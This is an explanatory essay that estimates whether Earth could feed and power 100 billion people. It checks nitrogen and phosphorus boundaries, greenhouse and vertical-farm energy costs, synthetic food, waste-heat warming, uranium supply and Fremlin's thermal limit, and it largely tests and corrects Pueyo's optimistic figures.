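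Household water is a much smaller problem. At 100 litres a day each, 100 billion people would use 3,650 cubic kilometres a year. Desalinating all of it would take about 11,000 terawatt-hours, roughly a third of the world's current annual electricity generation.

### Nitrogen

Plants need nitrogen to make protein, which is about 16% nitrogen by weight. If everyone ate 50 grams of protein a day, the nitrogen in their food would come to:

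100 billion × 50 g × 0.16 × 365 ≈ 290 million tonnes a year

People now convert about 165 million tonnes of nitrogen a year from the air into forms that plants can use, according to Globaia. They do this mainly in fertiliser factories and by growing crops such as soybeans, whose roots host bacteria that capture nitrogen. Food for 100 billion people would contain almost twice that amount, not counting any nitrogen lost between the factory and the plate.

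Supplying 8.3 billion people with 50 grams of protein a day takes 24 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, about 15% of the present input to farming. The input is larger partly because many people eat more protein than this, but also because crops take up only some of the fertiliser and animals excrete most of the nitrogen in their feed. At the present input per person, 100 billion people would need about 2 billion tonnes of nitrogen a year.

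Nitrogen would not run out, because it makes up 78% of the air. Turning 2 billion tonnes of it into fertiliser with electricity would take about 24,000 terawatt-hours. Pollution is the more serious limit. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Biogeochemical flows* describes how surplus nitrogen and phosphorus wash into rivers and coastal waters, where they feed algae that use up the oxygen and create dead zones. Some of the nitrogen also escapes into the air as nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that damages the ozone layer.

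Scientists have proposed nine planetary boundaries, or safety limits for the Earth's natural systems, one of which covers nutrient pollution. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) finds that humanity has crossed seven of the nine, one more than in 2023. Globaia puts the nitrogen boundary at 62 million tonnes a year and the start of the high-risk zone at 82 million. People already exceed the nitrogen boundary by a factor of 2.7, and 100 billion people with present habits would exceed it by a factor of 32.

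Crossing a boundary does not cause immediate collapse. In Thompson (2026), *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them*, the Earth scientist Katherine Richardson compares crossing one to having high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but not certain. The boundaries are therefore relevant to how many people Earth can support sustainably, not to the maximum number it can support.

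Using more fertiliser raises harvests less and less. Gerten and colleagues describe this with the formula:

Y = Yₘₐₓ × F ÷ (Yₘₐₓ + F)

F is the nitrogen that farmers apply per hectare, Y is the nitrogen in the harvest, and Yₘₐₓ is a ceiling that depends on the climate and farming methods. Suppose the ceiling is 200 kilograms. If farmers apply 200 kilograms, the crop takes up 100 and the other 100 are wasted. If they apply 400, the crop takes up 133 and 267 are wasted. Doubling the fertiliser raises the harvest by a third but nearly triples the pollution.

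Gerten and colleagues think farmers everywhere could get 75% of their nitrogen into the harvest. If farmers only used less fertiliser, they would reach 75% only at a harvest of 50 kilograms, a quarter of the same maximum. High yields with little waste therefore require better methods, such as giving each part of a field only what its plants can use.

Recycling could do even more, because adults excrete nearly all the nitrogen they eat. If *p* is the share of the nitrogen applied to fields that reaches people's food, and *r* is the share of the nitrogen in food that returns to the fields as treated human waste, then:

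new nitrogen needed = nitrogen in food × (1/p − r)

| Farming and recycling | Share reaching food | Share returned | New nitrogen for 100 billion people, million tonnes | People supported within the boundary, billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present input per person | 15% | 0 | 2,000 | 3 |
| 75% uptake, a quarter of food wasted | 56% | 0 | 520 | 12 |
| 75% uptake, no food wasted | 75% | 0 | 390 | 16 |
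| The same, with recycling | 75% | 80% | 156 | 40 |
| Nearly closed cycle | 90% | 90% | 62 | 100 |

The first row is calculated as if all of today's nitrogen went into 50 grams of protein per person, and it leaves out the small amount of human waste that farmers already use. American farmers apply about 160 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare of maize. The same rate on 2.3 billion hectares would come to about 370 million tonnes, which gives a rough check on the third row.

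A world of 100 billion people could therefore stay within the nitrogen boundary, but only if it wasted almost no nitrogen. Sewage works can also turn nitrogen back into harmless gas, which protects rivers, but farmers then have to replace that nitrogen with new fertiliser.

### Phosphorus

Phosphorus is harder to manage because it comes from mines, and no other element can replace it in bones, cell membranes or DNA. An adult needs about 0.7 grams a day, and the daily 2,500 kilocalories of maize contain about twice that. Food for 100 billion people would therefore remove about 55 million tonnes of phosphorus from fields each year. Globaia puts present use at 18.2 million tonnes, already about three times the boundary of 6.2 million.

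If phosphorus use per person stayed the same, 100 billion people would need about 220 million tonnes a year. Known reserves of phosphate rock are about 74 billion tonnes, of which roughly 13% is phosphorus, so they would last about 44 years. All known deposits, including those too expensive to mine today, exceed 300 billion tonnes of rock and would last about 180 years.

Simon's argument about scarcity partly applies to phosphorus. Rising prices would encourage miners to open poorer deposits and farmers to waste less, but they could not produce a substitute. Unlike oil, however, phosphorus is not destroyed by use. It remains in soil, sewage and sediment, and people can recover it if they are willing to pay.

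The recycling formula also applies to phosphorus. If 90% of it reached people's food and 90% of that returned to the fields, 100 billion people on the maize diet would need nearly 12 million tonnes of new phosphorus a year, almost twice the boundary. Both shares would have to rise to about 95% to bring the need below 6 million tonnes. Farmers are far from such rates today. The Stockholm Resilience Centre lists poor recycling of manure and human waste among the main causes of the pollution.

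### Feeding 10 billion people within four boundaries

The calculations so far use world averages. Gerten and colleagues instead modelled vegetation, crops and water on a half-degree grid like the one Franck and colleagues used. They applied four of the planetary boundaries, in most cases cell by cell:

- For biodiversity, farmers leave nature reserves and places where more than 5% of species are threatened.
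- For land use, forests regrow until they cover at least 85% of their natural area in tropical and northern regions and 50% in temperate ones.
- For fresh water, rivers keep enough of their flow each month to support their wildlife.
- For nitrogen, rivers and lakes receive no more than 1 milligram per litre.

The model then simulated a series of improvements to farming and diets. The table shows how many people could be fed after each step, calculated from the study's food totals and its standard of 2,355 kilocalories per person per day.

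| Step | Change, % of 2005 food supply | People fed afterwards, billions |
|---|---|---|
| Farming as in 2005 | – | 6.7 |
| Protect biodiversity | −12.4 | 5.9 |
| Regrow forests | −6.9 | 5.4 |
| Leave water in rivers | −4.2 | 5.1 |
| Limit nitrogen pollution | −25.1 | 3.4 |
| Move farming to where the boundaries allow it | +29.3 | 5.4 |
| Improve the use of water and nutrients | +35.4 | 7.8 |
| Halve food losses | +16.8 | 8.9 |
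| Eat fewer animal products | +19.9 | 10.2 |

Almost half the food supply of 2005 therefore depended on crossing at least one boundary. If farmers simply stopped crossing the boundaries, 3.4 billion people could eat. Nitrogen accounts for about half of the lost food. The 3.4 billion figure is close to the 3 billion calculated from the global nitrogen boundary, though Gerten and colleagues used a different measure of pollution.

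Moving farms and fertiliser would recover much of the loss because the damage is uneven. Farmers in eastern China, India and central Europe use too much nitrogen, while many in sub-Saharan Africa could use more without harming rivers. This step alone would reduce the world's farm area by 16% and its nitrogen use by 38%. It would also mean giving up crops or irrigation in parts of Asia where many people make their living from farming.

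The number of people the harvest would feed depends on how much each person eats. It ranges from 9.6 to 10.9 billion if the calorie standard varies with average needs across continents. The same harvest would feed around 13 billion people on about 1,850 kilocalories a day, the minimum that avoids undernourishment, but Gerten and colleagues consider that diet inadequate.

The study's estimate is cautious in some ways and optimistic in others. It excludes pumping ancient groundwater, desalination and new foods, all of which could raise the total. But it assumes that all the improvements happen together and that other measures limit climate change. It also leaves out phosphorus, which Gerten and colleagues say could limit food production about as much as nitrogen does. In some regions, including the Middle East and the Indus Basin, even the full set of improvements would not make up for the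 food lost by respecting the boundaries, so those regions would have to import food.

Conditions have deteriorated since 2020. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, reports that nutrient flows and biodiversity are in the high-risk zone, while land use and fresh water are in the less severe zone of increasing risk. Globaia finds that forests cover 64% of their original area, below the boundary of 78%. Its *Planetary Boundaries* (2026) points out that each yearly edition applies its own definitions, so a reading can change between editions even if the environment does not.

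The figure of 10.2 billion is an estimate of how many people could be fed sustainably, while 52 billion, the number who could live on American maize yields with ordinary waste, is closer to a maximum. The maize calculation leaves out wildlife, pollution and differences in climate, and it assumes that people will eat grain every day. Staying within the boundaries lowers the maximum by about four-fifths. Even with all the improvements in the study, farmers could feed only about a tenth of 100 billion people.

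### Greenhouses and indoor farms

Pueyo expects technology to close this gap. One of his main examples is the Netherlands, where farmers grow 100 times as many tomatoes per hectare as farmers in Nigeria. If the whole world farmed like the Netherlands, he argues, it could hold 70 billion people and still have a large food surplus.

The hundredfold advantage comes from comparing heated greenhouses with open fields, and it does not apply to staple crops. Dutch wheat yields are about 9 tonnes per hectare, two and a half times the world average. The Netherlands has about 1,000 square metres of farmland per inhabitant, which could supply three people with calories if farmers planted all of it with wheat. The surplus is possible, but wheat would have to replace most of the country's cows, flowers and tomatoes.

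Feeding the world on greenhouse tomatoes would take a lot of energy. A yield of 500 tonnes per hectare provides about 90 million kilocalories, a little over twice as much as maize, and a person living on tomatoes alone would need to eat about 14 kilograms a day. A Dutch greenhouse has typically burned gas containing about 300 kilowatt-hours of energy per square metre a year, or about 30,000 kilowatt-hours for each person it could feed. For 100 billion people, that would be about 17 times the world's present energy use. Greenhouses in warmer places need less heating, though many need cooling.

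Vertical farms stack crops indoors under electric lamps, which saves land but replaces free sunlight with electricity. Good lamps turn about 70% of their electricity into light. A healthy crop turns about 6% of this light into plant matter, and people can eat about half of the plant:

0.7 × 0.06 × 0.5 ≈ 2%

Each kilocalorie of food therefore takes about 58 watt-hours of electricity. One person's daily 2,500 kilocalories would take 145 kilowatt-hours, about five times what an average American household uses in a day. Feeding 100 billion people would take 5.3 million terawatt-hours a year, 29 times the world's present energy use. These figures leave out air conditioning and pumps.

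Pueyo claims that solar panels and vertical farms could together produce more food per hectare than open fields, and the arithmetic supports this. A very good maize field turns about 0.3% of the year's sunlight into food. Pueyo assumes that future panels will turn 30% of sunlight into electricity. If an indoor farm turned 2% of that electricity into food, the overall efficiency would be 0.6%. The panels could also stand in a desert where nothing grows. Feeding one person would take about 80 square metres of panels in the Sahara, compared with 230 square metres of maize field. For 100 billion people, the panels would cover 8 million square kilometres, nearly the whole desert.

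Lighting the crops to feed one person would also be expensive, at about $2,650 a year if electricity cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Pueyo expects energy to become ten times cheaper, which would reduce the bill to $265. Most people in rich countries could afford that, but the world's poorest could not.

### Food from microbes and the sea

Some bacteria get their energy from hydrogen instead of light. Factories can make the hydrogen by splitting water with electricity. The bacteria also need carbon dioxide, ammonia and minerals. The Finnish company Solar Foods already makes a protein powder this way. About a fifth of the electricity ends up as food energy, ten times the share in a vertical farm.

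People could not live on the powder alone, because it contains far more protein than they need and a lot of nucleic acid, which can cause gout and kidney stones. In a workable diet, people might get their 50 grams of protein from bacteria and the rest of their calories from fats and sugars that factories make from hydrogen and carbon dioxide. Chemists have made edible fat without farms since the 1930s, though never on anything like this scale.

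Making this whole diet from electricity, also at 20% efficiency, would take about 5,300 kilowatt-hours per person a year, or 530,000 terawatt-hours for 100 billion people. That is about three times the world's present energy use. In the Sahara, 8 square metres of Pueyo's panels could feed one person. Bacteria in a closed tank take up nearly all the nitrogen and phosphorus they are given, so little would leak into rivers.

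Using bacteria only for protein would take less energy, about 70,000 terawatt-hours a year for 100 billion people, but that is still more than twice the world's present electricity generation. Farmers would no longer have to grow protein but would still have to supply most of the calories.

Pueyo also suggests growing meat from cells and farming far more fish. Both need feed, and the sugar and amino acids for cultured cells now come mostly from crops. In measurements, farmed fish mostly convert 15 to 30% of the protein they eat into their own, well below the two-thirds Pueyo gives. Most are still more efficient than cattle, which convert about 10%, but using them to feed 100 billion people would require a huge supply of plants or microbes.

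He also proposes fertilising empty stretches of ocean and harvesting the fish. Cohen's figures imply that plants in water produce enough calories for about 400 billion people, and that people used only 2% of this plant growth in 1986. But most of these plants are microscopic algae. Tiny animals eat the algae, and small fish eat the animals. About 90% of the energy is lost at each step, so the fish contain enough calories for only about 4 billion people.

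Fish are mostly protein, so they could supply 50 grams a day to about 35 billion people if fishing fleets caught all the fish the ocean produces in a year. Providing that much protein to 100 billion people would require ocean plant growth to almost triple. That would mean spreading nutrients at sea, where excess nutrients already create dead zones near the coasts. Eating seaweed would avoid the losses along the food chain, although people can't digest much of it.

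### Which limit comes first

The table shows how many billion people each limit would allow. Best present practice means a maize diet at American yields, with 75% of nutrients reaching the harvest, a quarter of the food wasted and no recycling of human waste. The synthetic diet consists of bacterial protein and factory-made fats and sugars. It contains 1 gram of phosphorus a day, 95% of nutrients reach the food, and 90% of those are recycled from sewage.

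| Limit | Present practice | Best present practice | Synthetic food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's cropland | a little over 8 | 52 | almost none needed |
| A third of the rain on land | 37 | 200 | no practical limit |
| Nitrogen boundary | 3 | 12 | 140 |
| Phosphorus boundary | 3 | 6 | 110 |

Roughly a third of the rain falls on today's farms and pastures. The water limits apply to the world as a whole, and many dry regions would reach their own limits much sooner.

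If people stay within the planetary boundaries, phosphorus and nitrogen are the first limits in both columns for ordinary farming. If they accept the pollution, the limit is land, which could feed 52 billion people on plain maize. At 0.9% growth a year, the population would reach that number around 2230. If a quarter of calories came from animals, the limit would fall to 27 billion, which the population would reach around 2160. Clearing all the land de Wit thought farmable would raise both limits by half, but the limit on plain maize would then be 78 billion, still short of 100 billion.

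The synthetic food column is the only one in which 100 billion people fit within every limit, and only with nearly complete recycling. If no nutrients were recovered from sewage, the phosphorus boundary would limit even a population fed on synthetic food to about 16 billion. Factories can make food without fields or rain, but they would need about three times the world's current total energy use.

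## Energy use and waste heat at 100 billion people

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. This waste heat is now too small to affect the climate much, but it would grow with the population. If 100 billion people each used as much energy as the average person does today, their waste heat would warm the planet by about 0.4°C. If they each used ten times as much, as Pueyo assumes, the warming would be 3 to 4°C. Greenhouse gases would cause trouble much sooner if most of the energy still came from fossil fuels.

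### Why efficiency cannot remove waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's engine heats the air around it, and the energy that reaches the wheels becomes heat through friction in the tyres, the brakes and the air. A lamp's light warms the walls that absorb it. Only a little energy stays stored in materials such as aluminium or escapes to space as light. The Earth can get rid of the heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more.

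If every machine needed half as much energy for the same task, waste heat would halve, but with energy use growing by 1% a year it would return to its old level after 70 years. No invention can lower the heat that human bodies give off. At about 100 watts each, 100 billion people would release 10 terawatts (10 trillion watts) without using any machines, which is half the world's current rate of energy use.

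The world uses 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year, an average of 20.5 terawatts, or about 2.5 kilowatts per person. Spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, this is 0.04 watts per square metre. In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues estimate that all human changes to the atmosphere and land have caused a radiative forcing (an added flow of heat to the Earth) of 2.72 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

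Most of that forcing comes from greenhouse gases, which hold back heat that the Earth would otherwise radiate into space. Carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat for centuries after the fuel has burned, whereas a machine gives off waste heat only while it runs. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira writes in *Burning Coal Is Hot, the Global Warming Produced Is Even Hotter* (Scientific American) that within three to five months, a new power plant's carbon dioxide heats the Earth more than its boiler does, because the gas accumulates while the fire stays the same size. Over its lifetime, the gas traps more than 100,000 times the heat that the fuel released, according to *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing* (Zhang and Caldeira, 2015).

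*The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) puts today's waste heat at a thirty-sixth of the Earth's energy imbalance, which is the heat the planet absorbs minus the heat it radiates. Cutting waste heat would therefore do almost nothing about today's warming. At 120 times today's energy use, however, waste heat alone would be more than three times the present imbalance.

### Greenhouse emissions on the way up

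People emit about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels and cement, or 4.6 tonnes each. At that rate, 100 billion people would emit 460 billion tonnes a year. About half would stay in the air, raising the concentration by nearly 30 parts per million every year. The concentration was 425.6 parts per million in 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *How a record high energy imbalance is driving global warming* (2026). From that level, it would reach 560 parts per million, double the pre-industrial level, in less than five years.

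If population grew by 0.9% a year and emissions per person stayed the same, carbon dioxide would reach 560 parts per million around 2070, when there would be about 12 billion people. The extra carbon dioxide would then exert a forcing of 3.9 watts per square metre, compared with only 0.06 from waste heat.

To stop the warming, people would have to bring net carbon dioxide emissions to zero, as Forster and colleagues explain, and reduce the forcing from other greenhouse gases. At net zero, people can emit only as much carbon dioxide as they remove from the air. They now remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. Divided among 100 billion people, that would allow each person to emit 20 kilograms a year, about as much as burning 9 litres of petrol produces. If people removed 10 billion tonnes a year, each person could emit 100 kilograms, about 2%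 of today's average.

Fossil fuels could not supply 100 billion people for long. Marchetti's *On 10¹²* (1978), a study of how a trillion people might live, put coal and oil reserves at around a trillion tonnes of carbon. At today's use per person, 100 billion people would burn that in about eight years.

Pueyo expects the world to solve the carbon dioxide problem by the end of this century, long before the population could reach 100 billion. This is possible, and reaching 100 billion would require it, but the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere still rose by 3.8% between 2019 and 2025. Farming would also continue to emit greenhouse gases even after all coal plants closed. Methane, which comes partly from cattle and rice fields, and nitrous oxide, which comes mainly from fertiliser, already exert a combined forcing of 0.75 watts per square metre, about 19 times the forcing from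 waste heat.

### How much waste heat would warm the planet

Suppose the world has replaced fossil fuels with nuclear power. At today's average of 2.5 kilowatts each, 100 billion people would use 250 terawatts, or 0.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Pueyo assumes each person will use ten times as much energy as today. Total use would then be about 2,500 terawatts, or 4.9 watts per square metre, which is more than the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

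Pueyo says this would warm the atmosphere by about 1°C and calls that manageable. He credits the figure to the futurist Anders Sandberg. Pueyo had seen it in a tweet that he could not find again, and Sandberg confirmed the number when they met at a conference in 2024. Pueyo gives no calculation, but a very simple one produces almost the same answer. If the Earth's surface radiated straight into space, each degree of warming would increase its radiation by:

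4σT³ = 4 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 288³ ≈ 5.4 watts per square metre

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which links temperature to radiation, and T is the average surface temperature in kelvin. Dividing 4.9 by 5.4 gives 0.9°C.

In reality, greenhouse gases absorb most of the surface's radiation before it reaches space. Forster and colleagues estimate that each degree of warming increases the heat leaving the Earth by only 3.2 watts per square metre if nothing else changes. At that rate, the warming would be 1.5°C.

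Warming also causes other changes, most of which amplify it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Snow and ice melt and expose darker ground or sea, and clouds change in ways that probably let in more sunlight. With these feedbacks, each extra degree increases the outgoing heat by only about 1.2 watts per square metre. The feedbacks occur whatever causes the warming, so a calculation for waste heat has to include them.

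The usual measure of the combined effect is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Forster and colleagues' best estimate is 3°C, for a forcing of 3.93 watts per square metre. *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer estimate of 2.8°C. The table applies each assumption to 100 billion people.

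| Assumption | Warming at today's energy use per person, °C | Warming at ten times that use, °C |
|---|---|---|
| Surface radiates straight into space | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Greenhouse gases, no feedbacks | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Climate sensitivity of 2.8°C | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Climate sensitivity of 3°C | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Pueyo's estimate of 1°C would be right only if doubling carbon dioxide warmed the planet by just 0.8°C. Forster and colleagues consider it virtually certain that the true figure is above 1.5°C. With their likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, Pueyo's waste heat would warm the planet by 3.1 to 5°C.

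Waste heat might not affect the climate exactly as carbon dioxide does. People would release it mostly on land, whereas carbon dioxide exerts a fairly even forcing across the globe. Cooper and colleagues show that the pattern of warming affects the strength of the feedbacks. The oceans would also delay part of the warming for centuries. Neither effect is likely to bring the eventual warming down to 1°C.

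Warming of 3.7°C would make the world about as hot as it was in the Pliocene, roughly three million years ago, when the sea was many metres higher. According to recent reconstructions, that period was about 4°C warmer than pre-industrial times. People could survive in such a climate, but "manageable" understates the difficulty, especially since greenhouse gases would add to the warming.

Heat would be a more serious problem in the cities. At 40,000 people per square kilometre, the density in Pueyo's Algeria example, people using 25 kilowatts each would release 1,000 watts per square metre. That is as strong as the midday sun, and it would continue all night. Even at today's 2.5 kilowatts each, the heat would be 100 watts per square metre, so people would have to spread out or move the industries that use the most energy elsewhere.

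The amount of warming from waste heat depends mainly on the assumption that each person will use ten times as much energy as today's world average. That is 25 kilowatts each, more than twice the 11 kilowatts that the physicist Geoffrey West, cited by Goff, estimates for a present-day American. The warming would stay below 1°C if 100 billion people each used no more than about 6.7 kilowatts, which is well below the American level but 2.7 times today's world average.

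### Why solar panels add less heat

Nuclear reactors release energy that would otherwise have stayed locked inside atoms, so all of it is new heat for the planet. Fusion reactors would do the same. Sunlight, by contrast, warms the ground whether or not anyone puts a panel there. A panel turns some of the light into electricity, which becomes heat wherever people use it, but the total changes only because dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected:

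extra heat per unit of electricity = (reflectivity of the ground − reflectivity of the panel) ÷ efficiency of the panel

The table assumes panels that reflect 10% of sunlight and turn 30% into electricity. The reflectivities of farmland and sea are Marchetti's.

| Source of electricity | Extra heat per unit of electricity |
|---|---|
| Reactor that turns a third of its heat into electricity | 3 |
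| Panels on bright desert sand, which reflects 35% | 0.8 |
| Panels on farmland, which reflects 25% | 0.5 |
| Panels floating on the sea, which reflects 10% | 0 |

The figures for land are slightly too high, because the air would have absorbed some of the reflected light anyway. Panels in space that beamed power to Earth would lose most of the advantage, because the energy they delivered would otherwise have missed the planet.

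Pueyo rejects ground-based solar power because it would take up too much land. He calculates that 100 billion people would need about 21 million terawatt-hours a year. A square metre of panels in the Sahara could supply 660 kilowatt-hours a year, so they would need 33 million square kilometres of panels, about a quarter of the world's ice-free land. Pueyo concludes that people would have to rely on nuclear power.

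This calculation treats the 21 million terawatt-hours as electricity, whereas his estimate of warming treats it as heat. Supplying that much electricity with today's kind of reactor would release about three times as much heat, nearly 15 watts per square metre, and the warming could exceed 10°C. More efficient reactors would waste less heat, and people could use some of what remained to warm buildings.

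The tenfold increase also explains the need for so much land. At today's energy use per person, 100 billion people would need 3.3 million square kilometres of panels, an area about the size of India. Synthetic food would add roughly a quarter to that. But electric motors and heat pumps need much less energy than engines and boilers to do the same work, so the total could be smaller. There would be enough land, but people would still have to store electricity for the night and carry it across continents.

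### How long uranium would last

Pueyo claims that the Earth has enough uranium and thorium to power humanity until the Sun engulfs the planet, which is more than five billion years away. Marchetti estimated that seawater contains about 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium, which could release 10²⁰ kilowatt-hours of heat. At Pueyo's level of energy use, that would last:

10²⁰ ÷ (2.16 × 10¹⁶ per year) ≈ 4,600 years

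At today's use per person, it would last 100 billion people about 46,000 years. Both figures assume breeder reactors, which turn the common form of uranium into fuel. Only a few breeders operate today. Ordinary reactors use less than 1% of mined uranium, so they would reduce the 4,600 years to less than 46.

Ordinary rock contains far more uranium and thorium than the sea. But even if people could extract all the uranium and thorium in the Earth's crust, the supply would last only on the order of 100 million years at the rate Pueyo assumes. His claim would be closer to the truth at today's total energy use.

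For the next few thousand years, the difficulty would be scale. Breeder reactors supplying 2,500 terawatts of heat would consume about a million tonnes of uranium a year. Seawater contains about 3 milligrams of uranium per tonne, so people would have to filter at least 300,000 cubic kilometres of it a year, several times the flow of all the world's rivers. They would also need more than 800,000 large reactors, compared with about 440 now. At today's energy use per person, both requirements would be a tenth as large.

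### Reflecting sunlight

People could offset waste heat by reflecting more sunlight, as Marchetti proposed in his scenario of a trillion people. About 200 watts of sunlight reach the average square metre of the Earth's surface, so making the surface reflect ten percentage points more would remove 20 watts per square metre. For a trillion people, that would offset 10 kilowatts of waste heat per person. Marchetti thought the change would be "a very easy operation" in a heavily built-up world.

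Marchetti's cities could not raise the Earth's average reflectivity by ten percentage points on their own. He pictured building on 10% of the globe and leaving the rest wild, so that tenth would have to go from reflecting no sunlight to reflecting all of it. Offsetting Pueyo's waste heat would take a smaller average increase, about 2.5 points. Making 5% of the Earth's surface reflect 50 points more would be enough, but that area is about 25 million square kilometres, or roughly one and a half times the size of Russia.

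Pueyo proposes spraying sulphur into the stratosphere to form particles that reflect sunlight. Particles from today's air pollution, much of it sulphur, already cool the Earth by about 1.1 watts per square metre, so the idea is sound in principle. Offsetting 4.9 watts would take more than four times as much cooling. The particles fall out within a year or two, so they would need replacing for as long as people kept releasing the heat. CleanTechnica reports that the Earth's energy imbalance grows as countries clean up sulphur pollution. If spraying stopped in a world of 100 billion people, most of the warming it had offset would arrive within decades.

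Mirrors in space would have to block about 2% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so they would need an area of at least 2.6 million square kilometres, nearly that of Argentina. Pueyo thinks such mirrors are probably possible today but admits that the idea approaches science fiction. Much of this effort would be unnecessary if people used less energy. If each person used as much energy as today, the waste heat of 100 billion people would be less than half of the heating that air pollution now offsets.

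### Fremlin's limit

In 1964 the British physicist John Fremlin asked how many people could live on Earth if heat were the only limit. World population was then about 3 billion and doubling every 37 years. In Fremlin's *New Scientist* article, which Time summarised, people first kill off the wildlife on land, give up meat and farm every usable field. They then replace life in the sea with edible plankton, and by 2334 they number 3,000 billion. Giant mirrors in orbit warm the poles for farming, and factories later make food from minerals and waste, including human corpses.

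In this scenario, growth ends after about 890 years with 60 million billion people, or 120 on every square metre of the Earth, living in 2,000-storey buildings. Twenty-four doublings of 3 billion give about 50 million billion, so the timing is roughly right. By then people have sealed the planet's outer surface and use heat pumps to keep the inside cool. They have to ration their movements because moving produces heat.

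At 100 watts each, 120 people per square metre would give off 12,000 watts per square metre, about 50 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. A surface radiating that much would be about 400°C. Heat pumps can keep the rooms below it cool, but the energy that drives them also becomes heat. Even perfect pumps would raise the outer surface to about 600°C, and real ones would make it hotter. Time reports that Fremlin's planet would glow orange-red.

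Fremlin was only half serious. He wanted readers to see that people are free to choose "at what population density we want to call a halt". Goff points out that the calculation counts only body heat, not the heat from the industry needed to keep so many people alive.

Badescu and Cathcart (2006), in *Environmental thermodynamic limitations on global human population*, set a stricter temperature limit. They find that Earth could support at most 1.3 million billion people, about a fiftieth of Fremlin's number, if the surroundings may be no hotter than 27°C. They too count only 100 watts per person. At the 11 kilowatts a present-day American uses, the same heat would allow about 12 trillion people. This is still 120 times 100 billion, but 27°C is about 12°C above today's average, and that much warming would ruin most existing farmland and ecosystems.

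Energy use can reach such limits even if population stops growing. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that a planet like the Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by 1% a year. Their formula for warming leaves out feedbacks, so they regard its results as underestimates. A rough check supports this estimate, since at 1% annual growth waste heat would take about 870 years to rise from today's 0.04 watts per square metre to equal the sunlight the Earth absorbs. About a century later, the surface would reach the boiling point of water, the limit used in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026).

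If energy use grew 1% a year, waste heat would take about 350 years to warm the planet by 1°C, so the effect would be small throughout the 23rd century. Pueyo's scenario produces much more waste heat sooner because its energy use grows 120-fold in 300 years, or 1.6% a year.
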